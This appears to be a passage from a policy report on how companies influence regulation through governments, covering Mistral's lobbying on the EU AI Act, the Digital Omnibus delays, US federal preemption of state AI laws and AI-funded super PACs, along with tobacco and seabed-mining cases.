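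Mistral's best connection was Cédric O, who was France's minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a cofounder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing. His shares reportedly brought him €23 million.

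In its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), France's ethics authority for public officials, the HATVP, had considered O's plan for a consultancy soon after he left office. Corporate Europe Observatory says the authority forbade him to lobby his former colleagues in government or own shares in technology companies. The authority later confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). In another hearing at the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament said the authority might have seemed too permissive in a case that appears to be O's, though the member did not name him.

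O's critics also accuse him of changing his views for money. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules. In 2023 he wrote that the planned rules for foundation models would effectively prohibit European language models, and he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies opposing the rules.

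O testified under oath in May 2026 that his position hadn't changed at all. He said the provisions he opposed had entered the negotiations only in September 2023. That date can't be right, since Parliament had adopted its version in June and the open letter attacked it that summer. But his views may be more consistent than the two quotations suggest. He told the hearing that he supported strict rules for dangerous uses of AI, including some that would apply to his new education company, and objected only to regulating the technology itself. When he compared AI to hammers, saying that nobody regulates them although hitting people with them is illegal, Cyrielle Chatelain, who was questioning him, answered that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike.

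### Whether the companies changed their governments' minds

In December 2022, France and Germany accepted some duties for general-purpose AI. A year later, they rejected rules for foundation models. In between, one company appeared in France, another attracted large investors in Germany, and both lobbied at the highest level. This timing is the best evidence that the companies influenced the two governments' positions.

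But ChatGPT also became far more popular that year, and European politicians worried about losing out to American competitors. In April 2023 an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more "visible" on AI because of the media coverage. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, suggested that support for domestic companies explained the French and German position. That doesn't explain why Italy, which had no comparable developer to protect, signed the same paper. Industrial ambition or a favour to two large neighbours seems more likely.

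Academic research can't yet settle the question either. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cite O's move to Mistral as a case of the revolving door. In 100 news articles, they found 249 instances of what they classify as capture mechanisms. The claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it harms the national interest were among the most common justifications. But they say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

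On this evidence, the companies probably strengthened and sharpened a position that their governments were already moving towards. France might well have asked for lighter rules even without Mistral, but it seems less likely to have risked the whole Act over a type of model that no French company made.

Whether the public lost is a separate question. Rules for models cost small developers proportionately more than large ones, and without European developers, Europe would depend even more on American ones. However, far more European companies use these models than build them, so regulating only applications would have suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha but might have harmed much of European industry. Companies using the models would have had to answer for risks they couldn't inspect, while OpenAI and Google avoided most of the work of complying. Voss, a member of Merkel's party, rejected the joint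 paper and said that Europe couldn't "close our eyes to the risks".

Both companies were content with the result. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said late changes had significantly improved it. The Act placed the heaviest duties on a much larger American competitor, which may explain their satisfaction, but their comments also undermine the claim that binding rules for models would make European development impossible.

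### Mistral's agreement with Microsoft

In February 2024, before the Act had formally passed, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models on its servers. This embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to American technology. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

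Mistral's negotiations with Microsoft overlapped with its campaign against rules in the EU AI Act, according to *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the negotiations had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi had also reported that people involved in the Act noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

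The overlap doesn't show that Microsoft directed Mistral, which had its own reasons to want lighter rules. O was already attacking the rules in the summer of 2023, probably before the talks began, and €15 million was a small sum for a company that had raised €105 million within weeks of its creation. American developers could benefit from Mistral's campaign without arranging it, and it gained them the support of governments that might have been more suspicious of a request from Microsoft.

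The case for protecting European developers also weakened with time. By January 2025 Aleph Alpha no longer competed at the frontier, and Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) described Mistral as the only European start-up left that could plausibly rival OpenAI and Google. Germany had used its political influence to help a company that remained a competitor for little more than a year, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2023.

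### From calls for a pause to the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later. Rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI in products that already had to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices, would follow a year later.

Calls for delay grew in the summer of 2025. In June Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, proposed pausing the Act because the technical standards weren't ready, and Polish and Czech politicians supported a postponement. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start within weeks. The Commission publicly refused, and the general-purpose duties began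 on time.

The Commission then changed its position on the high-risk rules. On 18 November France and Germany called for a 12-month delay. The next day the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk rules would apply once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by fixed final dates at the latest.

Parliament replaced this flexible start with fixed dates, so that companies and the public would know when the rules would begin. It also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Governments in the Council supported both changes. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates and reports that the bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual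 abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

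The companies had asked for a two-year delay. They got 16 months for the listed uses, 12 months for regulated products, and no delay for the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most to frontier AI developers.

The voting rules worked against the companies this time. Four governments can block a new law, but the AI Act was already law, so blocking the Omnibus would have kept the original dates in place. Supporters of delay needed a proposal from the Commission, at least 15 governments and a majority in Parliament. Because agreement had to be so broad, it is unlikely that one company or national champion was responsible. The approaching deadline did help supporters of delay, because rejecting the Omnibus in Parliament in July would have left companies facing new duties within days.

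Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the proposals, article by article, with the lobbying messages of large American companies, and see those companies' influence in the proposals. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page (2026) summarises the comparison. Such similarities are worth investigating, but they can't show whose request the Commission followed. European manufacturers and several governments were asking for some of the same changes, and the American government was also pressing for weaker rules.

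### Whether late standards justified the delay

The Act's high-risk rules describe in general terms what a system must achieve, for example in accuracy or human oversight. Technical standards turn these aims into procedures and tests. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Company staff do much of the work in the committees of the European standards bodies, which were due to finish the standards in 2025 but did not.

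*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, accepts that more time would probably improve enforcement and legal certainty. Without standards, a small manufacturer of medical software might pay lawyers to interpret the rules and then have to rebuild its product when the standards appeared. Regulators would also struggle to judge whether the product complied. But Funcas argues that delay wouldn't attract investment or close Europe's technology gap, and would damage the EU's credibility as a rule-setter. Companies that had prepared for 2026 would also lose some of the benefit.

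How strong the argument is depends on how long the standards take. Suppose a rule gives the public benefits worth 100 million a year, and costs 60 million a year with standards but 120 million without them. If the standards are eight months late, waiting for them avoids a net loss of about 13 million. But if the legislature delays the rule for 16 months, the other eight months lose the public about 27 million in net benefits, so the delay does more harm than good. It would do more good than harm if the standards took the full 16 months.

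The Commission's proposal dealt with this problem better than the final law, because it could have let the rules start early if the standards were ready. Parliament's fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they no longer depend on the standards, which were the reason for the delay. The Act also allowed the Commission to write its own common specifications when standards were late. This might have made a shorter postponement possible, although the Commission would have needed time and experts to write them.

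Some delay was therefore reasonable, and governments that asked for it on these grounds weren't necessarily serving a company. The case for 16 months is weaker, since France and Germany had asked for only 12. O, who had fought the rules for models on Mistral's behalf, told the French parliament that he regretted the postponement. His new company makes AI products for children's education, and he thought strict rules should apply there even though they would be bad for his business.

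## Using federal power against state rules, and states against federal rules

The governments that wanted to delay the EU's AI Act had to win over most of the others. In the United States, a company can ask the federal government to override a state law it dislikes, or ask a state to fight a federal rule it dislikes.

### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or displaces, any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a whole subject. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power, and a president can't do so by executive order alone.

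Suppose country B is a federation of five states, and each requires its own safety test for gas heaters. Each test is worth 10 a year to that state's households. Passing the first test costs a heater company 10 a year, and each of the other four adds 4 because the procedures differ, so the company pays 26 in all. If the federal government replaced the five tests with a single, equally strict one, the company would save 16 and households would lose nothing. If it banned the state tests without replacing them, the company would save 26 and households would lose 50.

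The company has a fair complaint about facing five different tests, but it would gain even more from having none. A request for one national standard can lead to a single test or to no test, depending on how strict the standard is.

Congress has blocked state rules both with and without federal rules to replace them. When it ended federal control over air fares in 1978, it also barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, so no government set fares any more. The Clean Air Act largely stops states from limiting emissions from new vehicles, but federal limits apply instead, and a state can ask for a waiver. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* cites both as cases in which Congress deliberately preempted state law.

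A federal law can also set a minimum, called a floor, and let states set stricter rules. This protects households at least as well as the federal rule alone, but a company may still face several different tests.

### The letter that Devon Energy wrote

States can't override federal rules, but they can sue over them, and federal agencies take their objections seriously. In 2011 Scott Pruitt, Oklahoma's attorney general, wrote to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), accusing it of grossly overestimating the air pollution from new natural gas wells in his state. Lipton (2014) revealed in *Energy Firms in Secretive Alliance With Attorneys General* that lawyers for Devon Energy, an Oklahoma gas producer, had written the letter.

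Pruitt's office changed 37 of the draft's 1,016 words, according to CorpWatch's *U.S. Attorneys General Form Secret Alliance To Help Energy Companies*. Devon had told the office that the company had "no pride of authorship". A Devon representative called the timing of the letter "great" because the company was to meet the EPA and the White House that Friday, according to emails that The New York Times (2014) obtained through an open-records request.

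Pruitt's office defended the practice, saying that it asked energy companies for information to learn what harm federal rules would do, and that the content of a request mattered, not its source. Pruitt later told the Senate that he had been protecting an industry important to Oklahoma.

This defence is partly convincing. Gas production is important to Oklahoma's economy, and an attorney general who already distrusted the EPA might have agreed with the whole draft. But the defence doesn't explain why the letter omitted who had written it. EPA officials would reasonably give more weight to a state's view of its wells than to a producer's. Because Devon's lawyers were behind both the letter and the Friday meeting, the agency would have heard one company's argument twice and might have mistaken it for two independent opinions.

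The newspaper also found that attorneys general in at least a dozen other states were working with energy companies and other businesses, which were giving them record amounts of money. In February 2017, the day before the Senate confirmed Pruitt as head of the EPA, a court ordered his Oklahoma office to release its emails with energy companies, which ran to more than 7,000 pages. *The Pruitt Emails*, by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed him, describes lobbyists approaching the office, teaching its staff about an issue and sometimes drafting its letters.

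The emails are unusually good evidence of a bureaucratic subsidy because they show who wrote the text and how little the state added. They don't show that the EPA changed its estimates because of the letter, or that the old estimates were right. Proving capture would require evidence of both, so the emails establish only that there was a proxy government.

### Bank lending after 2004

In the early 2000s, several states had laws against predatory lending, such as mortgages with excessive fees or little chance of being repaid. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, ruled that most of these laws didn't apply to those banks. It substituted a much more general federal ban on lending without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey the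 state laws.

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) used this difference to study how the ruling affected mortgages. Comparing loans before and after 2004 would not have isolated the ruling's effect, because lending standards fell and house prices then collapsed across the country. The journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), describes a design that compares states with and without strict laws, and lenders that escaped those laws in 2004 with lenders that remained bound by them.

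Suppose, using invented figures, that after 2004 defaults in states with strict laws rise by 6 percentage points on national banks' loans and by 4 on other lenders' loans. In states without such laws, they rise by 5 and 4 points respectively. Where the ruling freed national banks from a strict law, defaults on their loans rise by 2 points more than on other lenders' loans. But they also rise by 1 point more where there was no such law, which must have some other cause. Subtracting that point leaves 1 point as the effect of preemption.

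The study found that preemption increased both risky lending and foreclosures, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. Quercia concluded that the state laws had worked and that national banks had taken advantage of their exemption. Earlier descriptive work by some of the same researchers is consistent with this. It found that national banks' share of subprime lending (loans to borrowers with poor credit) rose most in states where they had previously faced stricter laws, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *allowing national banks ignore state lending laws encouraged risky lending*. Their share in those states rose from 9 per cent in 2004 to 20 per cent in 2007.

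Preemption can explain only part of the mortgage crisis. Even in 2007, other lenders, which the OCC's ruling had not exempted, made about four fifths of the subprime loans in those states. The design also assumes that, without the ruling, the gap between national banks and other lenders would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. That could be wrong if, for example, national banks expanded fastest in strict-law states whose housing markets were about to fall. Lenders could also switch to a national charter, which would change who counted as a national bank.

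*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) supports the general finding. It compared counties where national banks had a large or small share of the market, in states with and without predatory lending laws. It treated the 2004 ruling as a sudden increase in the supply of credit and linked it to a local boom followed by a bust. Some borrowers and workers therefore gained for a few years, so a full account of the harm should subtract those gains from the later losses.

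The study of defaults does not show why the OCC acted. National banks wanted the ruling, but the OCC had its own interest in preemption, even if no bank lobbied for it. The agency is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and an exemption from state law makes a national charter more attractive. In 2010, Congress narrowed the agency's power to override state consumer laws.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

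In early 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas on AI policy. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed that developers who voluntarily cooperated with the federal government get relief from state rules on advanced models. Google called state rules on frontier AI a chaotic patchwork and asked the federal government to preempt them. Anthropic focused its submission on testing models for security risks and controlling chip exports.

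In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed state rules without creating federal ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called a ten-year ban too blunt and argued for a federal transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

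Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave federal officials several tasks:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
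- States on the list were to lose access to leftover federal broadband money, meaning money not needed to build networks.
- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices does so.
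- Two White House advisers were to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The draft law was not to affect state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI, but Trump didn't apply those exceptions to the task force.

The funding conditions work like the cheese tariff in the earlier example, because they give governors and local groups that want the broadband money a reason to oppose an AI law.

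Trump complained in the order that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, which is close to the problem OpenAI and Google had asked him to fix. He also objected that states were forcing "ideological bias" into AI models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, but that complaint looks like the administration's own. Like many politicians in both parties, he presented the policy as part of a race with America's adversaries.

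David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, was the person best placed to connect the companies and the government. In the memo creating the task force, the attorney general told it to consult Sacks and other White House officials on which laws to challenge, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. This gave an investor with many industry contacts a say in choosing targets, but it isn't evidence that he chose them for a particular company.

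### What the federal government did to state laws in 2026

Colorado's law required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and health care to take reasonable care against discrimination. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop it before it took effect on 30 June. The company argued that the law would force it to change the answers its model Grok gives, violating its freedom of speech, and that the law regulated conduct outside Colorado. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. The department argued instead that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

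Trump had singled out the Colorado law four months before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't have drawn his attention to it. But the suit gave the department a case to join, with a plaintiff that could show how the law would affect a real product.

No court ruled on the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people when companies use AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The two lawsuits may have hastened the replacement. But Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and Colorado had already postponed it once, so the state might have rewritten it anyway.

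The FTC was slower, asking only on 1 July for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. By then Colorado had repealed its law, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its view of a private lawsuit. The filing is hard to justify by a need for uniform safety rules or by concern about ideological bias in models. The EU, which the administration accuses of overregulation, was about to ban similar systems.

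Federal pressure had its clearest effect on a frontier AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who used to work at Google, had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. On 12 February a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but went no further in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes.

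The Utah letter did not preempt any state law. If it worked, it was because Republican senators didn't want to defy a Republican president. No public evidence shows that a developer asked for the letter, although large developers stood to avoid new duties if the bill failed. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so he kept the support of Republican voters despite opposing the White House on AI. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

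### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' investors and executives also tried to influence which politicians would decide on preemption. They mostly gave to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates they support.

The developers' disagreement was clearest here. Leading the Future's donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, supports candidates who want stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts spending at $54 million or more for Leading the Future and over $63 million for Public First.

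Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Committees that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, over $13 million of it from part of the Public First network. Micah Lasher beat Bores on 23 June by about 39 per cent to 35.

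Bores lost, and Leading the Future spent less than half as much as its opponents, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives good reasons to doubt that the group changed the result. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. The group's attacks brought him national attention and provoked much of the spending on his side. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company.

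Leading the Future did worse in South Carolina in November. It spent over $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, but she still lost in a strongly Republican state. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, also notes that most of the Republicans these committees backed lost. Democrats had a very good year everywhere, so Graham's defeat is weak evidence of what voters think of AI money.

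Overall, 41 of the committee's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats and would have won without it. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that crypto and AI committees had spent money on and that had a result by the morning after the election. The committees had lost nine of them.

Backing a winner doesn't secure a vote on preemption either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First's candidates lost more often, with 10 of 17 elected, but they included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado.

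Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about Bores. Crypto companies did something similar in 2024, when they spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown. If the strategy works, state legislators, especially those who plan to run for Congress, will probably sponsor fewer strict AI bills in 2027. Early signs suggest that it won't work. Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and two thirds of voters in an exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good.

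### One federal rule or fifty

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules. Proposals for such a law had become much less favourable to developers since 2025, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No state AI laws for ten years, and no federal rules instead | Rejected by the Senate |
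| White House framework, March 2026 | A "minimally burdensome" national standard would override state laws | Not law |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | No state rules on how developers build models for three years, unless Congress renews the ban | Split into several bills |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Federal rules replace state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | In committee |
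| FRONTIER Act, outline of November 2026 | Federal rules become a floor, and stricter state laws survive | No full text yet |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. As introduced, the bill came close to the single, equally strict test in the heater example, although it is debatable whether its rules matched those of the strictest states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would have turned the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

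Companies have a legitimate argument for uniform rules. State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Some rules conflict. Matt Schruers, the group's president, cites laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. He adds that small firms suffer most and may withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

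CCIA's best-known estimate is weaker evidence. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and provides little evidence of what it costs to comply with many laws.

The argument about small firms also fits some laws much better than others. Colorado's original law covered any business that used AI to make important decisions about people, so a small employer operating in ten states could have struggled with ten versions of it. Utah's bill covered only developers above the 10²⁶ threshold and put its heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such companies can afford lawyers in every state and can usually satisfy several similar laws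 with one safety plan.

State legislators who oppose preemption argue that they acted because Congress didn't. Removing their frontier laws before a federal one exists would leave developers with no binding rules written for the most serious risks, and three years is a long time for a ban when the technology changes so quickly. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the ban. They also warned that companies would use the ban in court to challenge other state laws.

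General laws would still apply, and states can use them against AI companies. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC*. But such suits usually come after the harm, whereas frontier safety laws require plans and reports in advance.

Few people on either side want 50 different rules for catastrophic risks. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle risks that cross state lines. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The disagreement is mostly about whether states may go beyond the federal rules. A developer that mainly wants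 uniformity should accept strict federal rules in exchange for a ban on additional state ones. If it opposes strict federal rules too, it probably wants less regulation, not just uniform rules.

Developers have taken different positions. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and some developers have supported particular state laws. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them.

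The elections made strict federal rules more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and that Trahan may go ahead with the floor version without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Companies that want to keep federal rules weak now have an easier task than those that want preemption, because they only need to help block a bill, though blocking it would leave the state laws in force.

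## Governments that lend companies a seat in international bodies

xAI could sue Colorado in its own name. In many international bodies only states have standing, the right to speak, vote or bring a claim, so a company needs a state to act for it. This doesn't have to be its home state.

A company may have many governments to choose from. Any of the WTO's 166 members may file a complaint, and the banana dispute of the 1990s made clear that a member can do so even if it has lost no exports. Suppose country A won't challenge the heater rule, so the company approaches country C, which makes no heaters. The legal work costs 3 million, and annoying country B would cost C's public another 1 million. If C's government has an *a* of 2, the company can get its complaint by doing the legal work itself and contributing slightly more than 2 million. If the rule costs the company 100 million a year, spending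 about 5 million is worthwhile even with a 10 per cent chance of winning. The company can also approach several governments and choose the cheapest.

How much one willing government can do depends on the body.

| Body | What a company needs a state for | What one state can achieve alone |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Filing a complaint | A hearing before a panel |
| International Seabed Authority | Sponsoring an application to mine | An application, and a deadline for the Authority to finish its rules |
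| International Maritime Organization | Voting, and speaking as a government | Speeches and proposals, but no decision |
| International and European standards bodies | The vote of a national standards body | One vote among many |

### Tobacco companies and plain packaging

Australia's plain packaging law took full effect on 1 December 2012. According to the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, it bans logos, brand imagery and promotional text on tobacco packets and allows only brand and product names in a standard style. Tobacco companies attacked the law in three ways, only one of which required another government's help.

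Tobacco companies first challenged Australia's plain packaging law in the country's High Court, arguing that it took their property without compensation. They lost by six votes to one in 2012, according to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine. Ranald (2019) points out that an Australian company would have had to stop there. But Philip Morris had a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which sued Australia under a 1993 treaty that let investors from either place sue the other's government directly. In 2015 the tribunal declined to hear the claim because the subsidiary had bought the Australian business in 2011, after Australia announced the policy, which the tribunal considered an abuse of the treaty. The tribunal therefore never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty's rules, and it ordered the subsidiary to pay part of Australia's costs. Another Philip Morris company did get a decision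 on Uruguay's packaging laws, and lost, according to the McCabe Centre's *Australia delivered third resounding legal victory in plain packaging laws*.

Ukraine filed the first WTO complaint against the law in March 2012, and Honduras and the Dominican Republic followed, according to Managing IP's *The WTO battle over plain packaging*. Cuba and Indonesia joined them in 2013, and Ukraine later dropped its case. A panel rejected the other four countries' claims in 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body upheld the decision in 2020. It had lost its quorum by then, but members whose terms had ended could still finish the appeal.

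Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of WTO dispute panel report* (2018) cites reports that Philip Morris and British American Tobacco gave financial and legal support to the Dominican Republic, Ukraine and Honduras. It doesn't specify which company supported which country or how much they gave, and it doesn't say that they supported Cuba or Indonesia. The group opposes the companies and its evidence is secondhand, but Brutger's research also describes tobacco companies paying for these WTO complaints, so the general claim is fairly safe.

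The complaining countries sold very little tobacco to Australia, so they had few sales to recover. Cuba, Honduras and the Dominican Republic had their own reason to sue, because they export cigars and could lose much more if plain packaging spread to larger markets. Indonesia also has a large tobacco industry. Ukraine's complaint is the hardest to explain without the companies' involvement, although they owned cigarette factories there. The tribunal in the Hong Kong case had examined how Philip Morris came to qualify as an investor, but the WTO panel had no similar reason to ask why Ukraine was suing.

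The companies lost every legal challenge to the Australian law, but the WTO case took eight years and may have delayed similar laws elsewhere. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges, and its law took effect only in 2018. Britain, Ireland and France didn't wait for the WTO panel's ruling. After the final ruling, British American Tobacco stressed that such decisions "do not set a global precedent", according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australia’s Plain Packaging Justified, Says WTO*. WTO rulings do bind only the parties, so the threat of new litigation remains.

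### Nauru and The Metals Company

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the seabed beyond national waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can apply to mine there only if a member state sponsors it. The Authority also reserves some areas for developing countries. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, gained access to one of these areas through a subsidiary in Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people.

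Nauru had good reasons to be a sponsor. It had exhausted most of the phosphate that once made it rich, and it could expect payments from seabed mining without financing any. It worried that it might have to pay for environmental damage, so in 2010 it proposed asking an international tribunal what a sponsor is liable for. The tribunal answered in 2011 that a sponsor isn't liable for damage the company causes if the sponsor has taken the measures needed to make the company comply. This made sponsorship much less risky for small states.

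In June 2021 Nauru used a rule that lets a sponsoring government demand seabed mining regulations within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, its Council must still consider an application and, on the company's reading, provisionally approve it. Other governments disputed whether approval was compulsory. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations, and the Council set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. Nearly 40 governments came to support a ban or pause on seabed mining. Nauru could trigger the deadline by itself, but it couldn't make the Council agree on regulations, and using the rule may have encouraged opposition by making mining look imminent.

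The Metals Company, which had first used a government with a seat at the Authority, turned to the United States in early 2025. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) describes this as a way around the stalled negotiations at the Authority. The United States could offer a permit because it has never joined the convention or accepted the Authority's control. Under a 1980 law, it claims the right to license its own citizens to mine in international waters, so the company applied through an American subsidiary.

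The company's first American application, in April 2025, covered about 25,000 square kilometres. The company later enlarged the area to about 65,000 square kilometres in a combined application for exploration and commercial mining, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In April 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency responsible, found the combined application fully compliant with the law. In May it certified a separate exploration application for another 122,000 square kilometres, which allowed its staff to begin a detailed environmental review.

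Certification isn't permission to mine. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In early December it was still waiting. Conservation groups had sued NOAA on 30 September over its certification of an exploration application, accusing the agency of withholding studies and other material that the public had a right to review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

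Both governments seem to have their own reasons for helping the company. Nauru wanted income, and the Trump administration wants to secure nickel, cobalt and other metals without depending on China. Nauru's help gave the company an exploration area and put pressure on the Authority, but it didn't win the company the right to mine. The Authority hasn't been captured in this case, since it has neither approved the mine nor written the rules the company wanted. An American permit would let the company mine without any change in the Authority's decision. It would also weaken Nauru's bargaining position, because the company would no longer need a sponsor.

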